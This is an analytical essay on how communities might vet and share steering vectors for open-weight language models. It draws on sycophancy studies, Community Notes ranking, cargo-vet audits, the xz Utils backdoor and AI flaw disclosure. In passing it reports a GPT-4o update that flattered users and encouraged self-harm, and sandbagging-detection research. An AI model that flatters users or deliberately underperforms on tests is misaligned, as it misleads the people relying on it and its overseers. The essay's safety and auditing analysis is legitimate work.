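Users' ratings of a vector may not reliably show whether they want it, because people tend to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

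*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" one, which scored lower on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Users of the objective chatbot also had about five times the odds of becoming less confident, though the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 13.6. Lower confidence could help a security team that overrates its defences but harm a pupil who is about to give up on algebra.

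If a hub ranked vectors by star ratings, a "less deferential" vector could therefore rank lower because it makes the model less deferential. Discussions in the last study averaged only 3.4 exchanges, and opinions might change over a school year. Until someone tests that, a vetter should ask raters specific questions, such as whether the answer corrected the mistake and whether they would want it for a particular task.

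### What people notice in steered text

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, as the first human evaluation of activation steering. They steered a variant of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. The 190 raters were native English speakers who had passed a test of recognising emotions in text. Each read 48 answers to one of 19 prompts and scored every answer from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. Ten people rated each answer.

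| Target emotion | Average rating, unsteered | Average rating at strength 0.35 | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of a ten-rater average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

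Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. But the texts stayed clear only up to a strength of about 0.15, so the large effects in the table came with less readable text.

The reliability figures are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from the texts and not from the raters. Diallo and colleagues call reliability high, which is true of the ten-rater averages but not of individual raters. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of roughly

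*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

To reach 0.8, a vetter would need about 6 raters for disgust and 13 for sadness.

An average rating can be reliable and still match nobody's opinion. If five teachers rate the acceptability of an answer's bluntness at 2 out of 7 and five novelists rate it at 6, the average is 4. Another five teachers and five novelists would probably produce the same average. Vetters should therefore report ratings separately for each community.

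People also noticed things that an automatic classifier missed. They saw sadness in texts steered towards fear, while the classifier mostly detected only the intended emotion. They also saw a clear increase in anger, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. The correlation between human and classifier scores averaged 0.78 across the six emotions. Each correlation compares only eight averages, most of which rise with steering strength, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would score a single answer.

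Concrete traits are easier to score. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), three people checked 600 outputs that a small OpenAI model had labelled as understeered, successfully steered or oversteered. One of the traits was whether an answer contained emojis. Cohen's kappa between the people and the model was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model in SteerCheck failed its comparison with people. For a "less deferential" vector, raters will probably agree more often on whether an answer contradicts the user than on whether it is rude.

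### Whether steering gives people what they want

Diallo and colleagues asked which emotions a text conveyed but did not ask whether anyone wanted them. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) came closer to addressing this. Fourteen people first rated their preferences, for example between budget and luxury, and then used four versions of a chatbot to plan trips, meals and gifts. One version relied on prompts alone. The other three also used a steering vector and differed in how its strength was set. In one, the user set it with a slider. In another, the system estimated it by showing the user pairs of answers. In the third, the system adjusted it in response to the user's messages.

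The correlation between people's stated preferences and the chatbot's answers was 0.11 with prompts alone, 0.26 with automatic adjustment, 0.46 with the slider and 0.59 with the paired answers. With the paired answers, however, the strength of the vector had almost no correlation with what the chatbot recommended (0.04). One participant ended up with a strong budget setting by mistake and had to keep asking for more luxurious gifts. The 0.59 correlation may therefore reflect people's prompts more than the vector.

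No steered version scored significantly higher than prompting for satisfaction, perceived control or likelihood of use. Still, all 14 participants chose a steered version as their favourite. Six preferred the slider, five the automatic adjustment and three the paired answers. Some wanted direct control, while others were happy to let the system learn from the conversation. The study was too small and its tasks too low-stakes to show what a school or a security team would prefer.

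### Testing against a community's own answers

A vetter could also ask each community for reference answers and measure how closely the model matches them. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind, *STEER-BENCH*, from 30 pairs of contrasting forums on Reddit, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. GPT-4o read comments from both forums in each pair and wrote multiple-choice questions with a separate correct answer for each forum. The benchmark tests steerability in general. Chen and colleagues steered 13 models with prompts and fine-tuned some of them, but didn't test steering vectors.

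The best models chose the community's answer about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for people. This gap may overstate people's advantage, because they picked between two answers and could skip communities they didn't know. Models did well on diet and religion, where the communities have clear norms, and worse on music and technology. Accuracy on abortion ranged from 28% to 81% across models.

GPT-4o's answers matched those of four human annotators well (kappa 0.815), but they are still a model's summary of what a forum's members think. A model that matches that summary doesn't always serve those members well. A security team, for example, may want a less deferential model because such a model doesn't share the team's assumptions. For vetting, each community would do better to write the answers it would want from a model rather than the answers its own members would give.

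### How people choose models on hubs

Most people who download a model never see a controlled study of it. In spring 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use them (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). Among users, 40% called a model's size critical to their choice, 38% its documentation, 14% its download count and 8% its likes. Their most common worries were that a model would perform worse than claimed (42%) and that its documentation would be incomplete or unclear (32%).

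The worry about poor documentation is well founded. Only 22% of publishers said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models, and 64% said time pressure often or always gets in the way. Users complained of undocumented base models, which would be especially serious for a steering vector, since it works only with a particular model. Publishers and users also disagreed about where to put 16 of 20 kinds of information. For example, most publishers put test results in the README file, while the largest group of users looked for them in the model card. Some of this disagreement may come from confusion over names, because on Hugging Face the README file is the model card.

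Few users check for themselves where a model came from. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 40% of respondents relied on tags and model cards to verify a base model, and only 15% audited it or inspected its weights. When documentation was missing, respondents searched elsewhere, ran small experiments or switched to another model. Only about 5% of the invited users took part, and they may be more careful than most. The survey covered whole models, so habits with steering vectors could differ.

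Computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) trusted their peers' judgement of a model more than any other source, including third-party companies, and trusted vendors least. They doubted public leaderboards but kept using them. A school may therefore trust another school's experience more than a laboratory's report. The other school is a good source on what pupils need, but it may never have tested whether the steering vector makes the model answer harmful requests.

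### Who decides what a model is steered towards

Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that the field hasn't settled how steering targets should be specified, "nor by who". They suggest their toolkit can help. It does make trade-offs visible, for instance by plotting answer quality against how well the model follows instructions at different steering strengths, but this leaves open whose preference should determine the strength.

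In practice, several people share the decision. The maker of a "less deferential" vector defines deference by writing the contrastive pairs. A school chooses the vector and its strength, and the result affects the pupils, who may not know the vector exists.

The case for letting users decide is that they know what they need and bear most of the consequences. The main objection is that they often choose flattery. An operator such as a school can consider users' long-term interests and answer to parents, but a company might make the model deferential to keep customers talking. One reasonable division would let the operator set a range of steering strengths and let users see and adjust the setting within that range. Neither should be able to exceed a common limit on harmful answers.

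### How Community Notes ranks by agreement between opponents

Some decisions affect everyone on a hub, such as where to set that limit or which vectors to recommend on the front page. In a simple vote, the largest community would win. Suppose 80 novelists and 20 teachers vote on two vectors:

| Vector | Novelists in favour | Teachers in favour | All voters in favour | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
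| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 59% | 55% |

Vector A wins the vote, but vector B wins if the ranking uses the lower of the two groups' approval rates. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which looked for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both support, describes this ranking method as perhaps the simplest form of bridging, which means ranking by agreement across a divide.

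The social network X uses a more elaborate form for Community Notes, short corrections that users write and attach to misleading posts. It replaced majority rule with bridging in March 2022, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. The system doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers who usually disagrees with whom from their past ratings, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) explain in *Two Fault Lines*. It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

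*r̂* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where μ is a baseline shared by all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's general generosity, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of opinion. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal once the model has accounted for viewpoint, and a note needs a high *i*ₙ to appear.

If μ is 0.5 and two average raters are at opposite ends of the line, with *f*ᵤ = 1 and *f*ᵤ = −1, a note with *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0 gets a predicted rating of 0.8 from both. A partisan note with *i*ₙ = 0 and *f*ₙ = 0.4 gets 0.9 from the first and 0.1 from the second. Adding more raters from the first rater's side would raise the partisan note's average rating, but not its *i*ₙ.

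### Where Community Notes succeeds and fails

People repost a post less once it has a published note, and its author often retracts it, according to research summarised in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated inaccurate and 1.6% of those it rated accurate, though Grok's ratings could be wrong.

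The main failure of Community Notes is that most posts with proposed notes never get one that is rated helpful. The share is 91%, according to a finding cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). The notes that do appear take more than 24 hours on average, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes did not get enough agreement.

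A single line of opinion also misses some disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Small communities have a different problem. Only 7.8% of notes in Greek appeared, compared with 10.9% of notes overall, and the gap disappeared after adjusting for the number of ratings per note.

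### Whether agreement can settle technical findings

Suppose the security team finds that the "less deferential" vector makes the model answer many more harmful requests. Novelists who like the vector might rate this report as unhelpful, and a bridging rule would then hide it, just as it hid accurate notes about elections. Disputed measurements should be repeated instead. Both groups might also agree on a wrong result because they trust the same faulty judge model.

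The best counterargument is that helpful notes tend to be accurate, at least in some domains, according to research cited in *Community Notes*. But a rater can often check a note by opening its source, and can't check a vector's reported failure rate just by reading the report. Agreement between opponents becomes strong evidence when both run the test. If novelists who want the vector approved and a security team that wants it rejected both measure roughly the same increase, bias on either side is unlikely to explain the result.

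Bridging is better suited to choices that involve values, such as which harms to test for and how much risk the common limit should allow. Even for these choices, a hub needs bridging only when one decision must apply to everyone. Novelists can use a vector that schools reject, so when communities disagree, the hub could publish each community's ratings instead of hiding the vector.

X's version would probably not work for steering vectors, because it needs a huge number of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos had data from more than a million raters, far more than the small community that shares steering vectors could supply. Teachers, security staff and novelists may also disagree about rudeness, caution and creative freedom, and a single line can't represent all three disagreements. A small hub could ask raters which community they belong to and rank vectors by the lowest approval rate among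 the groups, but it would have to confirm that raters belong to the communities they claim.

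## Lessons from shared review of open-source software

Communities that disagree about a steering vector can still share the measurements behind their decisions. Programmers face a similar problem, because most software contains code written by strangers and no project has time to check all of it. Some programmers share the work. In one serious failure, a trusted contributor turned out to be the attacker.

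### How cargo-vet records an audit

Programmers who use the language Rust build software from packages called crates, which anyone can publish. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, offers a tool called cargo-vet that rejects a new crate until someone the project trusts has audited it. According to Mozilla's *Cargo Vet*, people skip such audits mainly because they are too much work. But projects often use the same crates. When Mozilla counted, Firefox used 406 crates, the Rust compiler 357 and a program called wasmtime 310, and all three used 107 of the same ones. If the three teams used the same versions and shared their results, they could cover those 107 crates with 107 audits instead of 321.

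Each audit refers to a named criterion with a written description of what the auditor must check. Cargo-vet comes with two. "Safe-to-run" means that a developer can run the crate on their own machine without surprises, such as hidden cryptocurrency mining. "Safe-to-deploy" also requires that the crate won't create a serious security hole in software that handles untrusted input. Projects can add criteria and decide who may certify them. At Fuchsia, a Google operating system, any trusted developer can certify the two standard criteria, but only specialists can assess code that bypasses Rust's memory protections.

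The auditor then records one of three findings:

- A version entry means that the auditor checked one exact version in full.
- A delta entry means that the auditor checked the changes between two versions and found that the crate still meets the criterion.
- A violation entry means that the listed versions fail the criterion.

Delta entries can save a lot of reading. In one of Mozilla's examples, a full audit would cover 2,033 lines, but building on an existing audit of another version leaves only 17 to review.

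Mozilla makes the tool easy to adopt by letting a project start with all its existing crates on a list of exemptions. The first run therefore passes before anyone has audited anything. A hub that copied this approach for steering vectors would need to label tested and exempt vectors differently, or users would mistake untested vectors for approved ones.

### How projects reuse one another's audits

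Each project that uses cargo-vet keeps its audits in a public file alongside its source code. To import another project's audits, a developer adds the address of that project's file to the settings, and cargo-vet handles the imported audits much like the developer's own. LWN's *Vetting the cargo* explains that if one trusted project has found nothing wrong with a crate, others have little reason to repeat the work.

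A project can import another project's audits while keeping its own standards, as the software project Aranya does with audits from several organisations. If project A imports from B, and B imports from C, A does not automatically receive C's audits. B's custom criteria have no effect in A until A matches them to its own. A can also downgrade B's "safe-to-deploy" to "safe-to-run", or exclude B's audits of a particular crate if the two disagree about it.

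The main weakness of cargo-vet is that an importer can't tell whether the auditor did the job properly. Mozilla admits that "there is no real way to check their work" and advises projects to accept audits only from known people whom they would let approve a stranger's code without a second opinion. Organisations can also certify crates they wrote themselves, so an entry in cargo-vet isn't always the work of a third party.

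### What rOpenSci's reviewers check and how long it takes

Cargo-vet's standard criteria concern security. rOpenSci, a community of scientists who write software in the statistical language R, also reviews whether a package is useful and well made. A volunteer editor assigns two reviewers to each package, and they discuss it with the authors in a public thread where everyone uses their real name. An accepted package gets a badge that links to the discussion, as rOpenSci's *Software Peer Review, Why?* describes.

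A program first produces an automatic report on the package. According to rOpenSci's *Guide for Reviewers*, reviewers then assess its documentation, code and ease of use, and try it on a problem of their own if they have one. The guide quotes one reviewer's advice to approach a package as a naive user and ask, "What did I think this thing would do? Does it do it?" This advice would work well for steering vectors too. Someone who has read only the label "concise" may notice at once that the answers are also curt, which the maker no longer notices after reading hundreds of them.

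rOpenSci gives reviewers three weeks to finish and package authors two weeks to respond. *How much work is onboarding?* (2018) reports a median of 5 hours per review and a mean of 9, based on times that reviewers reported for 136 of 184 reviews. With two reviewers, a package takes an average of about 18 hours, not counting the editor's and authors' time. Some reviews take much longer to complete because authors can put them on hold for up to a year.

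BSSw's *A Community of Practice around Peer Review for Long-Term Research Software Sustainability* dates the start of rOpenSci's review scheme to 2015. By May 2026, rOpenSci had reviewed 264 packages, or about two a month. Even at this pace, workload has been a problem for editors and reviewers, and rOpenSci's *Editorial Challenges and Solutions in Software Peer Review* (2022) describes efforts to automate more of the work. If a hub received 100 steering vectors a month and spent 18 hours reviewing each, it would need about 11 full-time reviewers. A scheme for vectors would therefore have to automate most tests and reserve expert review for the vectors that affect the most people.

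rOpenSci acknowledges that reviewers may be less critical when authors know who they are. It believes that public discussion makes up for this by discouraging unsupported comments, but it offers no measurements. Its badge also has a limitation that cargo-vet's version entries avoid. Authors continue to develop their packages after acceptance, so the badge can link to a review of code that has since changed.

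### How a trusted maintainer put a backdoor in xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. For years, Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of the work. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, then complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

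In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that would let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the attack from 1,020 code changes, 307 mailing-list messages and other records. They found that the attacker mainly wrote code in 2022 and did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, including translations and improvements to the build system. Much of this work looked useful, so anyone judging Jia Tan by it would have had good reason to trust them.

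Most of the backdoor was in compressed files that supposedly tested the software. Such files are normal in a compression project, and they have no readable source code. The script that activated the backdoor was in the package Jia Tan released but not in the public source code, so someone who read only the public source code would have missed the script. Released packages often differ from the public source code for legitimate reasons, so the extra script did not stand out.

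Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins to his test system had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version and 0.3 seconds without it. By then, the backdoored versions had reached Fedora, Debian, openSUSE and several other Linux distributions (CNCF, *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*), though mostly their pre-release versions.

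Freund's discovery supports behavioural testing, since he noticed a change in the software's behaviour before he read the malicious code. But it also depended on luck, because he might not have investigated if the backdoor had run faster. The backdoor gave access only to someone with the attacker's private key, so no ordinary login test would have revealed its purpose.

Cargo-vet's version audits might have helped against a similar attack on a Rust crate, because the tool shows auditors the package users download and not just the public source code. A careful auditor could still have overlooked the disguised script. Cargo-vet also lets a project approve everything a trusted publisher releases until a chosen date. A project that trusted Jia Tan in this way would have accepted the backdoor automatically.

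The maker of a steering vector could build a reputation in the same way, by publishing ten good vectors before a harmful one. A good record may justify testing a maker's vectors after a stranger's, but each new file still needs its own test. Vetters also build reputations, so a widely used vector should have results from more than one vetter.

### How people report flaws after release

Some flaws appear only after approval. In software security, a person who finds one usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before telling the public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that researchers at Google waited 90 days before they published a flaw in ChatGPT. But *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) observed that researchers who studied attacks on machine learning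 tended to publish without warning the developers. Software security also has a public catalogue, run by the non-profit MITRE, that gives each known vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to the same problem.

Cattell and colleagues argue that the usual process for software needs changes before it works for AI. People expect a model to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is far more valuable. Many serious complaints about models, such as those about bias, also fall outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability.

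They therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The person who finds one submits prompts and the resulting answers. The maker checks whether the examples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour conflicts with the model's documentation. An independent panel hears appeals, because otherwise a maker could reject inconvenient reports. Once the maker accepts a report, its examples become a permanent test, repeated regularly in case the flaw returns in a later version.

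For a steering vector, the label and the bundle's description would state the intent. A nihilism vector that produces gloomy stories would then not be flawed, but one that produces wrong dates might be. Under this definition, a maker could avoid every complaint by describing the vector vaguely or excluding all serious uses. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by proposing that widespread uses count as part of a model's scope even if the maker never mentioned them.

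A good report also has to reach the right people. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The systems asked for between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Most recorded the model's name but had no standard field for its version, although developers said they needed the version. Anyone who found a flaw that affected several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each.

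Longpre and colleagues designed a single form with six required questions and up to 30 in total. It produces a machine-readable report that the person who found the flaw can send to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. The researchers improved the form with feedback from people who used it to report real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave the handling of flaws that spread from one AI product to another for future work. Steering vectors would often raise this problem, because a report might concern the vector's maker, the hub, the model's developer and every service that uses the vector.

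A 90-day delay before disclosing a flaw makes less sense for a steering vector than for most software. The delay gives a software maker time to fix the problem before attackers learn of it, but the operator of a steered model can remove the vector at once. Announcing that a vector weakens refusals also doesn't help attackers much, because they can already download models that don't refuse. Prompts that get past a model's safeguards are more sensitive, since they might work on other models too. A vetter could therefore publish the warning immediately and give the prompts only to people who need to reproduce the result.

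### How to withdraw an approval

In cargo-vet, a project withdraws its approval by recording a violation, which blocks the affected versions even if they are on the list of exemptions. Mozilla also limits how long trust in people lasts, so an organisation that approves all releases from one of its own accounts has to renew that approval at least once a year. Audits of exact versions don't expire, because the audited code never changes.

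A project that uses cargo-vet could continue to rely on a withdrawn audit until someone updates its imports. Cargo-vet normally downloads the latest imported audits each time it runs, but its "locked" mode skips this step, and Mozilla's recommended setup for automatic checks uses that mode.

The response to the xz attack also shows that withdrawing compromised software can be messy. Debian replaced the compromised version with older code but named the package "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1" so that computers would accept it as an update. GitHub disabled the project's page, which broke the links to the evidence in Freund's report, and Patrakov (2024) had to repost them on the same mailing list using the address of a surviving copy. More than a year later, researchers at Binarly still found the backdoor in a dozen Debian images on Docker Hub, according to the security vendor Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*.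 Debian's team reportedly declined to remove the images because they were historical files.

A hub should clearly mark a withdrawn steering vector and keep its audit record and test results available, even if the hub removes the file. It can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, so steering tools could check each vector's hash against a public list of withdrawn files before loading it. Operators of offline services would need to download the list regularly, and nobody could force them to do so.

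### What changes when reviewers check a vector

An auditor can often tell what Rust code could do by reading it, but nobody can tell what a steering vector does by reading its numbers. The difference between two versions of a vector is also a list of numbers, so cargo-vet's delta audits, which review only the changes between versions, won't work for vectors. Each new version needs a new round of tests, even if the maker calls it a small correction.

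Sharing reviews saves less work for steering vectors than for Rust crates. Hundreds of projects can use the same crate, while a test result for a vector applies only to people with the same model file and configuration. If three communities use three versions of a model, each learns little about its own version from the others' tests. They could save the most work by agreeing on a few common configurations before anyone starts testing.

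Shared vetting could be more reliable for steering vectors than for software, because anyone with the same files can repeat a vetter's tests, while it is hard to confirm that a cargo-vet auditor read the code with care. Open weights help because the model doesn't change unannounced, as a company's private model can. A community could expose invented results with little work by repeating a random tenth of a vetter's tests and comparing the answers.

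The repeated results won't match exactly if the model samples its words at random or the second vetter uses new prompts. Suppose one vetter finds 12 failures in 300 prompts and another finds 19 in a fresh sample of 300. The rates are 4.0% and 6.3%. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two samples of *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*),

which is about 1.8 percentage points here. The gap of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance, so neither vetter need have made a mistake.

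Vetters can also combine their results. If two of them each see no failures in 300 random prompts from the same population, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from about 1% to about 0.5%. By contrast, two reviewers who read the same code may overlook the same line.

### An example of a shared audit record

The following example is an illustration, and all its names and numbers are invented. A group of technical writers wants a vector that makes an 8-billion-parameter model answer in bullet points. They decide in advance to accept it if at least 80% of answers use bullet points and the share of harmful requests answered rises by no more than 3 percentage points, even after allowing for chance. They then publish and sign this audit record:

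| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vector file | SHA-256 hash beginning 4f1c |
| Model file | SHA-256 hash beginning 9a07 |
| Configuration | Layer 14, strength 1, added at every position after the prompt, with the steering tool's name and version |
| Tests | 300 how-to questions and 300 harmful requests, all in English, each with and without steering |
| Bullet points | 66 of 300 answers without steering, 273 with it |
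| Harmful requests answered | 9 of 300 without steering, 11 with it (6 newly answered, 4 newly refused) |
| Not tested | Other languages, other strengths, long conversations |
| Tester's interests | Uses the vector for its own manuals; received no payment from the maker |
| Verdict | Accepted for English manuals |
| Expiry date | Six months after the tests |

With the vector, 91% of the answers use bullet points. The model answers two more harmful requests than before, a rise of 0.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the true rise is probably no more than 2.8 points, just within the writers' limit.

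The verdict has an expiry date because in six months people may have invented new ways around the model's safeguards, or the writers may be using the vector for something else. The measurements don't go out of date, since the vector and the model file stay the same.

A Hindi-language advice service for farmers then considers the same vector. It confirms that its vector and model files have the same hashes, and it uses the same configuration. It imports the English results on harmful requests but ignores the writers' verdict, just as a project using cargo-vet can ignore another project's custom criteria. The service mainly needs to know whether answers about pesticides still include safety warnings, which the writers never tested.

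The service asks the model 300 questions about pesticides in Hindi. Without steering, 12 answers lack a necessary warning. With steering, 39 do, because 31 answers lose their warning and 4 gain one. The net loss is 27 warnings, or 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The service had set a limit of 2 points, so it rejects the vector and publishes its own record with the Hindi questions and answers.

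Both records can be correct. The writers' results still hold for English how-to questions, and the service has no reason to report a violation of their criteria. The service's findings may still help the writers, because a vector that shortens Hindi answers by dropping warnings might do the same in an English chainsaw manual. A Hindi recipe site could read both records and accept the vector after running its own test.

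But if the service repeated the English tests and the model answered 60 of the 300 harmful requests instead of 11, chance could not explain the gap. The two groups would first check whether they had used the same settings and counted answers the same way. If they had, a third group would repeat the test. If that group also found about 60, the writers would mark their approval as withdrawn, explain why, and notify the maker, the hub and everyone known to have imported the record.

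## Who could do the vetting: developers, platforms, public institutes and auditors

The technical writers in the last example tested their vector because they wanted to use it. Most users can't do the same, so they need someone to test vectors for them and warn them when an approval no longer holds.

### Existing auditors test whole models

Specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes already test AI systems for safety on behalf of outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they employ only a few hundred people full-time to test the most advanced systems. When companies give them private access, the testers mainly check for deception and for help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Testers also specialise. For example, SecureBio assesses biological risks, while Transluce emphasises tests that look inside the model,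 a skill close to the one needed to vet steering vectors.

Brundage and colleagues do not describe any organisation whose task is to vet shared steering vectors, but they weren't looking for one and may have missed a small group that does this. Vetting the vectors would still be a new kind of work for the established testers.

Developers of open-weight models report few relevant tests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that fully assessing such a model requires testing it after people alter it, and they list steering among the alterations to test. They read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report of such tests, and those tests covered fine-tuning. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

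Even a thorough test of this kind would not replace vetting individual vectors. The developer would learn how much harm steering could do to its model in general, but a user would still need to know what a particular file does.

### Open weights remove the access problem

Auditors of closed models depend on the company for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, they usually send prompts and read the answers, and rarely if ever see the model's internals. They often have only days to finish, and seldom more than a few weeks. Some companies limit how fast auditors can send prompts, or change the model during the test without telling them. The company also decides whether auditors can test its next model, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

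With an open-weight model, a vetter can download the files, record every activation and take as long as necessary. The maker of a vector can't punish a critical vetter by withholding the next model. Two vetters who distrust each other can also test the same files without asking anyone's permission.

The files don't show how the maker chose the contrastive pairs, or whether a bank's assistant uses the approved vector at the approved strength. Someone who tests the bank's service from outside has the same problem as an auditor of a closed model. Casper and colleagues add that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise legal protection to good-faith researchers, and that some impose legal or technical obstacles to testing their safeguards.

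### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Relevant skill | Threat to independence | Source of money | Reach | Power after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Know their own model best | Want the model to look good | Own revenue | Readers of the model's documentation | Can warn users |
| Hubs | Automatic checks of many files | Want uploads and traffic | Own revenue | Everyone who downloads there | Can label or remove the file |
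| Public institutes | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Government priorities | Taxes | Readers of their reports | Can publish a warning |
| Private auditors | Testing models for clients | Need repeat business | Clients and donors | Clients, and the public if the contract allows | Can withdraw their own approval |
| University and non-profit consortia | Designing tests for steering | Depend on donors and on publishing new results | Grants and donations | Small, unless a hub displays their results | Can withdraw their own approval |

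A model's developer could save other testers work by publishing the unsteered model's answers to a common set of test prompts. But it has little reason to test thousands of other people's steering vectors, especially if the results would make its model look fragile. It also can't recall an open-weight model. When outside tests in 2025 found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI could restore an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn from people who already had it.

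A hub is best placed to reach users, because it can show a warning next to the download button. But it could not test every model itself. Casper and colleagues report that hubs such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break the hubs' own rules. A program can check a file for malware on its own, but the full battery of behavioural tests also takes many hours of human work.

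Public institutes have more staff than most non-profits. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, has 15 to 20. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has far fewer resources than AISI. AISI has some relevant skills. In December 2025 it announced a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and four of its researchers helped write the paper by Casper and colleagues.

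A government institute doesn't depend on vector makers for money, but it has to justify its work by national priorities. It will give less attention to a vector that makes customer-service answers curt than to cyberattacks. It may contribute most by repeating a sample of other people's tests. Institutes could also work together to write and score steering tests in languages other than English. AISI and CAISI belong to an international network whose members include Japan, Kenya, France and South Korea, and nine of the ten members announced a joint test of AI agents in July 2025.

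Private auditors have experience with contracts, confidential files and deadlines. In December 2025, eight evaluation organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards, which could naturally include a common format for audit records. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Their usual clients are large AI companies, and a hobbyist can't afford the same fees.

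Researchers designed most of the tests described in earlier sections, including SteerCheck and SteeringSafety, so a consortium of universities and non-profits would start with the most relevant expertise. It would struggle to keep the work going, because academics advance by developing new methods, and a routine test of yet another formality vector is unlikely to be published. Grants also end, while each new version of a model needs new tests. A consortium would therefore need permanent staff for routine testing and a hub willing to display the results.

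### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest hub, may soon have an owner with its own interests in AI. In September 2026, Nvidia, which has the biggest share of the AI chip market, confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. It has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware.

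Some observers worry that Nvidia will still steer developers towards its own products. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) also points out that the purchase would show Nvidia which models are becoming popular and which datasets its customers download. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that US Department of Justice officials asked in October whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

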